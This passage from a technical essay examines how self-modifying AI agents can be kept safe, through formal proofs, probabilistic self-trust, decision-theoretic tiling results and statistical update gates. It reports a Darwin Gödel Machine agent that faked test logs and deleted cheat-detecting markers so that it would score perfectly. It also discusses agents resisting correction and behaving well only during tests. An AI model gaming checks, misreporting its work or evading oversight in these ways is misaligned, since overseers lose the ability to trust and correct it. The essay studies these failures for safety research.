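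The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers a model, and the world may differ from it. On a wet road, the following car might brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. If it speeds up when the gap is exactly 25.4 metres, it hits the leader at about 5 m/s even though it obeyed every check. The second run-time check detects the mismatch only when the car is already braking and has no better option. A designer can plan for worse roads by setting A to 3, but this raises the required gap to 35 metres.

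Fulton and Platzer's proof also assumes that the learner can observe the entire state directly, whereas a real car has to estimate positions and speeds from its sensors. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that most existing proofs concern simple models, such as the positions and velocities of two cars.

A specification can also leave out cases that matter. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Engineers can hope to list all the wires that lead to a motor, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways an agent could harm people, such as by giving persuasive but bad advice. Engineers can detect some errors in a physical model by comparing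 its predictions with measurements, but if the specification omits a kind of harm, the monitor raises no alarm when that harm occurs.

The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, addresses these gaps. It calls for a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. This makes the assumptions explicit, so people can criticise and improve them. But the guarantee is still only as good as the model and the specification, and both must cover much harder subjects than the distance between two cars.

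The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has been pursuing a related programme that Dalrymple originally led. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of the plan, from early 2024, aimed to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon (ARIA, 2025). The programme expanded its work on tools instead.

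In 2026 Nora Ammann took over as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

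These are sensible places to start, because programs and chip designs have exact descriptions. A proof that an agent cannot escape its container would also strengthen every monitor that depends on the container. But success there would not show that anyone can write an adequate model of society or a complete specification of harm.

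## Agents that trust themselves by expected utility

A monitor protects people only from harms that its designers can define, so it also matters whether an agent would choose to keep its own safeguards. Agents that act only on proof have trouble approving successors that use the same theory, because Löb's theorem blocks the natural argument for trusting them. Some researchers have therefore dropped the proof requirement and use agents that assign probabilities to outcomes and take the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent can build a successor if it expects at least as much utility from building it as from not building it.

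An agent that reasons with probabilities only needs to expect that its successor's confident conclusions will usually be true, rather than prove that everything its successor proves is true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Self-reference still causes trouble because the agent must form beliefs about its own probabilities.

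### A probability function that almost describes itself

An agent that knows its own probabilities may have to evaluate the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%." If the agent assigns it 20%, the sentence is true and the agent should be certain of it. If the agent assigns it 40%, the sentence is false and its probability should be 0.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way to handle such sentences, which Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had worked out. They looked for a function P that gives every sentence a probability, in a language that can also mention P. The function must be coherent, meaning that it matches some probability distribution over the models of a theory. P(φ) is then the total probability of the models in which φ is true. Ideally, P would also describe itself exactly, so that for all rational numbers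 a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

No coherent P can satisfy the principle. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the principle gives "P(G) < 1" probability 1, so P(G) must also be 1, a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P(G) < 1" also has probability 1, and the principle implies that P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

The draft therefore keeps only the left-to-right half of the principle. P is certain of every true statement that places one of its values strictly inside an interval, but it may be unsure of the exact value. The value for the 30% sentence must be exactly 0.3, since any other value leads to a contradiction like the ones above. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, P is certain that this value lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001. It assigns a probability of about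 30% to the value being slightly below 0.3 and about 70% to its being slightly above.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof that such a function exists. For each coherent P, take the set of coherent functions that are certain of every interval statement true of P. A fixed-point theorem then implies that some P belongs to its own set. The proof gives no way to compute this P. P also cannot be certain of the general statement that it satisfies the principle, because that would lead to a contradiction, much as in Gödel's second theorem.

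This design is still vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows how the paradox can arise in a closely related setting. Let bₙ be the probability that agent n or some later agent presses the button. Agent n must press if bₙ₊₁ is below 1, and otherwise may do anything. If some bₙ were below 1, bₙ₊₁ would be too, so agent n would press and bₙ would equal 1, which is a contradiction. Every bₙ is therefore 1, and no agent is required to press. The probabilities remain consistent with one another even if no agent ever presses, in which case they are all wrong.

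A comment on Yudkowsky's announcement describes a second problem, which is that an agent's beliefs can be self-consistent and still misjudge the actions it rejects. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. Action A yields a utility of 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true, so its expected utility should be about 9. Action B yields 5. The principle allows P to assign probability 1 to the agent taking B, and more than 0.5 to G conditional on the agent taking A. The agent then calculates an expected utility below 5 for A and takes B, which is consistent with the probability P assigned to B.

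### What a logical inductor trusts

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a computable method that treats probabilities as market prices. On day n, a share in the sentence φ costs Pₙ(φ), and it is worth $1 if φ is true. A theorem prover settles more sentences each day. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it, where exploiting it means that the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover.

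A logical inductor can assign useful probabilities to claims about programs whose safety its theory cannot settle. If ZFC neither proves nor refutes the safety of the controller that moves the motor only after finding a contradiction in ZFC, the inductor's probability that this controller never breaks the stop rule converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ, its probability that the controller breaks the rule within f(n) steps tends to 0 as n grows. An agent that acts on expected utility could therefore use the controller, although it would never become certain that the controller is safe forever.

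A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence also comes to match the probability it expects to assign later. That alone is a weak kind of trust, because the two can match even when an agent is sure that it will later reach exactly the wrong conclusion. If such an agent gives φ a probability of 50%, it expects to end up at 0 or 1 with equal chances, so its expected later probability is also 50%.

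A stronger condition resembles the soundness schema, with "confidently believed" in place of "provable":

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

This fails for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below p". An agent that learns that its later probability is above p knows that the sentence is false. The actual theorem replaces the sharp test "above p" with a gradual one. Let w be 0 if the later probability is at most p, rise in a straight line to 1 as that probability goes from p to p + δ, and stay at 1 beyond that. Write 1(φ) for the quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n. Then:

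Eₙ[1(φ) × w] ≳ p × Eₙ[w]

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall tends to 0 as n grows. The theorem allows φ, p and δ to change from day to day, as long as a computer can generate them efficiently.

The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), puts it roughly as follows. Conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 95%, the inductor now assigns that sentence a probability of at least 95%, even if its current unconditional probability is low. The inductor can still outperform its later self on paradoxical sentences, such as "my later probability for this sentence is below 0.5". It assigns this sentence a very low probability conditional on the later probability being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5.

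This trust holds only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds on how quickly it develops are poor. When an agent approves a successor, its beliefs may still be badly wrong. The theorem is also about the same inductor with more time to compute, whereas a redesigned successor may form its beliefs differently. A logical inductor does not make decisions, so an agent also needs a decision theory.

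### Decisions that need no rewriting

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A design tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones.

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and each observation includes the agent's memories. Some actions are self-modifying: they overwrite the policy's response to certain observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For a robot that alters its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to use the iron.

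The effective policy, eff(π), produces the same outward behaviour as π without self-modification. One finds it by replacing a self-modifying action in π with its counterpart, writing the overwritten responses into the policy, and repeating until no self-modifying action remains. Demski and colleagues assume this procedure always ends in a single result.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button. It forgets its first choice before making the second, but it knows which round it is in. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. Suppose we add a third option in round one, "rewire", in which the agent presses green and modifies itself to press green in round two.

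| Round one | Round two | Effective policy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Green, green | $10 |
| Green | Red | Green, red | $0 |
| Red | Green | Red, green | $0 |
| Red | Red | Red, red | $5 |
| Rewire | Green | Green, green | $10 |
| Rewire | Red | Green, green | $10 |

The theorems are about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of $100/2 − $10/2 = $45. But an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential, would refuse once the coin had landed heads, so it would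 gain by rewriting itself before the flip. An updateless agent would pay without rewriting itself.

#### The proof for UDT 1.1

UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and adopts the one with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before any observation. By the theorem, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if policy fairness holds, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This assumption rules out environments in which an agent gets less utility because of, say, the programming language it runs in.

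For the proof, let π be any self-modifying policy. Since eff(π) contains no self-modifying actions, it is its own effective policy, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility. So for every self-modifying policy there is an equally good policy that does not self-modify. In the table, both policies that rewire the agent earn $10, and so does pressing green twice.

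Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response in advance, so no agent-moment has to trust another. Also, no realistic agent could plan for every observation at once.

#### The harder case of UDT 1.0

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses only the response to the current observation and treats its other responses as uncertain. Suppose that in round one the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to pressing red in round two, whatever it does now. Red is then worth 0.9 × 5 = $4.50, green is worth 0.1 × 10 = $1, and rewiring is worth $10, so the agent rewires itself. Even if the probability were only 0.1, green would be worth $9 and rewiring would still be better.

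The first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination, which says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good overall, so by coordination the corresponding action in that version looks at least as good. That action modifies nothing, so the agent cannot strictly prefer the self-modifying one. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

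A second theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. It covers self-modifying actions that overwrite exactly one other response and do not force any further self-modification. The proof compares such an action m with the options that modify nothing:

1. By a finer version of fairness, m is worth the same as its counterpart together with the later response that m would have forced.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair made up of a non-modifying action now and any response later.
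3. The agent expects at least the value of the best pair if it supposes only that its later response will be the best one in a joint comparison.
4. The agent is certain that the best later response in the joint comparison is also the best one when considered alone.
5. The agent knows that UDT 1.0 will choose that response, so supposing it adds nothing.

So some non-modifying action is worth at least as much as m. The agent never has to predict which response it will choose later, which satisfies the Vingean principle.

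Steps 3 and 4 are assumptions, though, and step 3 is a strong one. In the button example, it means the agent expects $10 from pressing green now and making the jointly best choice later, before it has worked out what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. They also describe all their results as mathematical sketches, and their model allows only self-modifications that are sure to work.

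An updateless agent also relies on its prior, which is a problem because a logical inductor's earliest beliefs, formed before it has had time to compute, can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses later information whenever that helps. For example, suppose Omega's coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice flips. If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done after those same flips, the agent should estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and pay. Demski and colleagues have not found conditions that make a logical inductor treat the results of its own computation in this way. Demski's earlier work with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for such reasoners, but no tiling theorem.

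### When an agent keeps its utility function

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. At each step, their agent acts on the world and selects its next policy or utility function.

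One of their examples is a chess program with a bug in its text interface. A certain command replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so total utility is at most 10. The program averages 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops. It can enter the command and still make its usual move in the same step.

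| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if its policy could not change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, with the policy it will really have | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may enter it by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that it would play worse. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. It may still tamper with the chess program to obtain rewards without winning.

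The theorem requires an agent that can work out exactly what each future policy would do, so the result does not meet the Vingean principle.

#### Small errors that grow

The theorem also requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that come within ε of the best expected utility at the start. If γ is the discount factor, such an agent may by step t have adopted a policy whose expected future utility falls short of the original policy's by as much as

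ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the agent can accept a large loss if it comes late enough. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound on this loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and reaches 10, the most the agent can lose, at step 67. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor of γ of this worst case, though many agents would do better.

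Errors in knowledge do not grow like this if the agent still optimises perfectly. With the same γ, an error of up to 0.01 per step in the utility function lowers expected utility by at most 0.2 at any time, and an error of up to 0.01 in beliefs lowers it by at most about 1.65. Such an agent pursues a slightly wrong goal, but it has no reason to adopt a successor that pursues that goal less well.

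### Stable preferences and the stop rule

The theorems about UDT and realistic agents show that an agent has no reason to change its preferences. This claim concerns expected values rather than which runs are permitted, so it is not itself a safety property. It helps keep the motor still after a stop signal only if the agent's preferences already forbid the movement. If the utility function rewards lifting crates and gives no weight to the stop signal, a realistic agent will keep ignoring the signal. It will also resist its designers' attempts to correct the function, a problem that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They add that an agent meant to learn its values from experience may modify itself so that it stops learning.

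Even with a suitable utility function, the UDT theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification. If an agent is certain that nobody will ever press the stop button, deleting the stop flag does not change its expected utility, so the theorems do not rule out the deletion.

Discounting removes the reason to put off pressing a button forever, but it creates another gap because it shrinks the penalty for late violations. Suppose an agent loses all its future utility if it breaks the stop rule. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 100 reduces the agent's utility, as evaluated at the start, by at most 10 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.0003. An agent that optimises only to within 0.01 could therefore begin by installing a successor that obeys the stop signal for 99 steps and ignores it from then on.

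## Update gates that replace proof with statistical tests

An agent cannot calculate exactly how much utility a successor will earn in the real world, but it can try the successor on sample tasks. Several recent self-modifying agents built on language models choose their changes this way. They do not have to prove that a successor's theory is sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. However, a bad change can do well on the tests by luck or because the successor cheats.

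### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's demand for proof with tests on programming benchmarks. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of Python code around a language model that never changes. A round on the SWE-bench benchmark goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of being picked, and having many working children lowers it.
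2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive therefore accepts children that score worse than their parents, and the score only affects which agents have more children. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

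The original agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks, which are real problems in Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, according to The Decoder. The improvements also helped when the researchers switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

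Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that unit tests had passed, though it had never run them. The agent later read the log and took it as evidence that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues then used the system to reduce such faked tool use. The agent's code attached special markers to the records of real tool calls, so a marker in the language model's own text showed that it was imitating a call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they saw more of this cheating when the functions were visible. They caught the deletion because the archive records every code change. More trials would not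 have exposed it, because the agent's measured score really was perfect.

#### What its successors change

Later systems search more efficiently or let the agent edit more of itself. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score can poorly predict how good its descendants will be, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the descendants' scores to decide which agents to develop further. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents learn by comparing their own runs on different tasks, or by comparing their run with another agent's on the same task. This raised the Polyglot score of an agent using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, though the two used different language models.

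In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. Its main experiments still keep the language model, the evaluation and the choice of parents fixed, and the paper does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which goes further by evolving a reviewer along with the coding agent. The reviewer gives feedback before the full benchmark run.

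### Separating proposals from confirmation

Picking the highest scorer favours lucky agents. If 80 agents each solve half of all tasks on average, the best score on a sample of 60 tasks will typically be about 65%. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the same effect. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Statistical Gödel Machine to limit such errors. A proposer may use any method and any earlier results to find a candidate. The system then freezes the candidate and compares it with the current version on newly drawn data. It adopts the candidate only if the comparison passes a statistical test.

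Each test has some chance of accepting a change that is no improvement. At a constant 5% per test, 40 worthless candidates would produce two false acceptances on average. The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore has an error budget, which is a limit on the chance of even one false acceptance over the system's whole life. For a total budget of 5%, the limit for the kth confirmation test can be

α_k = 0.05/[k(k + 1)].

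Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n limits add up to 0.05 × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is below 5% for any number of tests. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it also stays below 5%.

Suppose the old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and we count only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. If the new version is no better, it wins each of these with probability at most 1/2. The table shows how many wins in a row it needs to pass.

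| Confirmation test | Limit on the chance of false acceptance | Wins needed, with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 6 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 7 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 25 |

The required evidence grows slowly but never stops growing. If every test allows at most 17 such comparisons, no candidate can pass from the 81st test on. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if each test has a summable limit of this kind and the strength of its evidence has a fixed bound, the system will almost surely adopt only finitely many changes.

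The default test in the 2025 version wrongly multiplied the evidence from all proposals into one running product and accepted a candidate whenever that product was at least 20, the threshold for a 5% budget. A strong first candidate could raise the product to 100, and a harmful second candidate that halved it to 50 would still pass. The tests in the revision start afresh for each candidate.

#### What the experiments found

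The 2025 version reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark. The revision no longer calls this gain certified, because the figure came from a mismatched comparison. Across the 30 matched pairs of training runs, the gain was 1.5 points.

One of the new experiments tunes a program for numerical integration on 36 problems with known answers. Over 2,000 simulated runs at one accuracy setting, a system that adopted every candidate that looked good on a small sample accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine never accepted one, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the other system, but it needed almost nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at a constant 5% significance level also prevented all harmful changes and used slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel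 Machine.

In four artificial settings with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. It also rejected more of the useful changes. In one setting, it accepted 5.0 per run, compared with 5.4 under the constant 5% limit.

The last experiment trains a neural network to classify photographs. In each round, the system trained three copies of the current network at different learning rates, picked the best on one set of images and compared it with the current network on 25,000 random draws from another set:

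- In round one, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current network on 954. The system adopted the candidate.
- In round two, the counts were 401 and 405. The system rejected the candidate, although it had scored 0.4 points higher on the images used for selection.

On another 12,804 images, the adopted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected candidate was about as accurate as the network it would have replaced. A single run with two tests shows that the procedure works, but it is too little data to estimate how often the gate makes the wrong decision.

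### Can a gate stay safe and keep accepting changes?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit its total risk without bringing improvement to a halt. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth candidate if it is unsafe, and let uₙ be the chance that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

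- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and
- u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … is infinite.

The main theorem is that a gate that classifies candidates by their measured features cannot meet both conditions if δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1. The schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)] falls this fast, with p = 2. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap, so that every set of feature values that safe candidates can have also has some chance of occurring among unsafe ones. It also limits how much more common such values can be among safe candidates. It follows that

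uₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is a number below 1 that can be chosen close enough to 1 for pβ to exceed 1. With p = 2 and β = 0.6, uₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^1.2, and these terms have a finite sum.

Suppose a gate's decision depends on one score per candidate, and the scores of safe and unsafe candidates follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A gate that lets through 1% of unsafe candidates can accept 9.2% of safe ones. If it lets through only one unsafe candidate in a million, it can accept about one safe candidate in 11,500.

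#### Where the assumptions fail

Scrivens acknowledges that the impossibility result does not apply to slower schedules such as 1/(n ln² n). In the bell-curve example, a gate with this schedule meets both conditions, although it accepts safe changes less and less often.

The theorem also assumes that the gate never has much more evidence about later candidates than about earlier ones. A statistical gate can run more tests on later candidates, making the safe and unsafe groups easier to tell apart. If a new version wins 60% of its comparisons with the old one, a number of comparisons proportional to log k is enough for it to pass the kth test almost every time. The theorem therefore limits gates with fixed evidence, much like the result about finitely many changes.

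To avoid this problem, Scrivens proposes a verifier that accepts every candidate close enough to a known safe controller. Suppose the controller keeps a vehicle at least 2 metres from every obstacle in a fixed list of situations, and a change of one unit in its parameters moves the path by at most 4 metres. Any controller less than half a unit away is then safe in those situations. The verifier never accepts an unsafe candidate, and it can accept a constant share of safe ones.

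The verifier works because safe candidates occur within half a unit of the original and unsafe ones never do, which violates the overlap assumption. A classifier that measured the same distance could apply the same rule, so the result does not support Scrivens's conclusion that verification can do what classification cannot. Success depends on knowing a region in which every candidate is safe, and a proof is one way to establish such a region.

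The verifier's "unbounded utility" also means less than the name suggests, because it counts safe changes whether or not they improve anything, and all of them stay within the same small region. To move outside that region, the agent must verify a new centre.

In a test on the language model GPT-2, a change was "safe" if it kept the model's prediction error on ordinary text below a set limit. All 50 sampled changes inside the region were safe. Scrivens used samples to estimate the model's sensitivity to changes and multiplied the estimate by five, which does not prove that the whole region was safe. The 50 safe samples alone support only the claim that less than about 6% of changes in the region are unsafe.

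### Limiting which models the agent can reach

An agent that tests all its versions on the same tasks may overfit to those tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, relate this danger to the set of all models that the agent's self-modifications could produce. They measure the set by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1.

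They prove that if the VC dimension of the reachable set is finite, some fixed number of examples is enough to learn a nearly best model in the set, whatever the data distribution. If it is infinite, no number is enough for every distribution. The limit on VC dimension must apply to the whole set, because any single program has VC dimension 0. If an agent can turn into any program, its reachable set has infinite VC dimension.

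The Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if the new model belongs to a set, fixed in advance, with limited VC dimension, and its measured error is lower than the current model's by at least 2ε + τ. ε is the largest gap between measured and true error for any model in the set, and τ is the required improvement. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30%, the best model in the set has 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes. The agent can reuse the same test data for every change because ε covers all models in the set at once.

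A statistical guarantee requires a very large test set. Suppose an agent may become any program of up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. By the standard bound for finite sets of models, estimating every such program's score to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 million tasks. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer tasks may be enough in practice, but the guarantee then no longer holds. The guarantee also depends on the agent not weakening the gate. Wang and colleagues say that the gate must be fixed, enforced from outside or protected by a further gate.

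### Limiting the share of bad changes

A less strict gate controls the proportion of accepted changes that are bad. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) call the expected value of this proportion the false evolution rate. Their method, TRUST, counts a change as bad only if it lowers the true average score by at least a chosen tolerance.

Each change the agent accepts reduces how much of the error budget later tests use. This budget limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, and it was 30% in the experiments. If the agent has already accepted nine changes, one bad change now makes up at most a tenth of the total, so a test with a 10% chance of error uses only 1 percentage point of the budget. A language model decides how much of the budget to use on each candidate, but the guarantee does not depend on its judgement.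 It does assume that reusing test tasks inflates scores by no more than a chosen amount, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the exact amount from data.

The TRUST experiments used two question-answering benchmarks, one programming benchmark and two language models, with 30 rounds and five runs for each combination. A greedy gate accepted any change that scored higher on the validation tasks. On average, 45.6% of the changes it accepted brought no true improvement, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The final gains were close, at about 23.6 points for the greedy gate and 24.8 for TRUST. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate accepted no changes and the other accepted three across all its runs, so a strict lifetime budget can stop nearly all progress when there are only 200 validation examples.

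The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings in the experiments, it allows an expected 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by 10 points or more. Smaller losses do not count, so five changes in a row could each lower the score by 9 points, for a total of 45, and none would count as bad.

### What a passed test certifies

These statistical tests support claims about average performance on a chosen measure, for data drawn in a specified way. If an agent deletes the markers that reveal its cheating, a statistical gate can correctly certify that its score has risen. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. For example, a new motor controller that solves 1% more tasks but turns the motor after a stop signal once in a million runs counts as an improvement.

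A designer can test for violations of the stop rule directly. If a controller breaks the rule with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below one in a million with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is exactly one in a million:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,995,731.

Showing with 95% confidence that an updated agent breaks the stop-signal rule less than once per million runs takes about 3 million runs without a violation. For 99% confidence, it takes 4.6 million. If one violation occurs, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million runs in total. Every run must include a stop signal, because a run without one cannot break the rule. At one minute each, 3 million runs take 5.7 years on one machine, or about 50 hours on a thousand.

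A self-modifying agent needs new runs for every successor. If the 5% error budget covers all updates, the first successor needs 3.7 million clean runs, the tenth 7.7 million and the hundredth 12.2 million. The first hundred together need just over a billion. This is feasible for a simulated motor, but not for an agent if each trial involves people or expensive equipment.

Even after a successful test, the remaining risk may be too high. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion runs would produce about a thousand violations. If every permitted run must obey the stop rule, the failure rate must be zero, and no number of clean runs can show that it is.

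The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the runs that will occur in use. An agent that can tell tests from real use could obey the stop signal only during tests.

Proof can greatly reduce the number of trials needed if it shows where violations can occur. Suppose a designer proves that a controller can break the stop rule only if the signal arrives while the code is being replaced, and that the signal arrives then in at most one run in a thousand. The overall failure rate will be below one in a million if the controller fails in fewer than one in a thousand of those runs, and about 3,000 trials of that situation without a violation are enough to test this.
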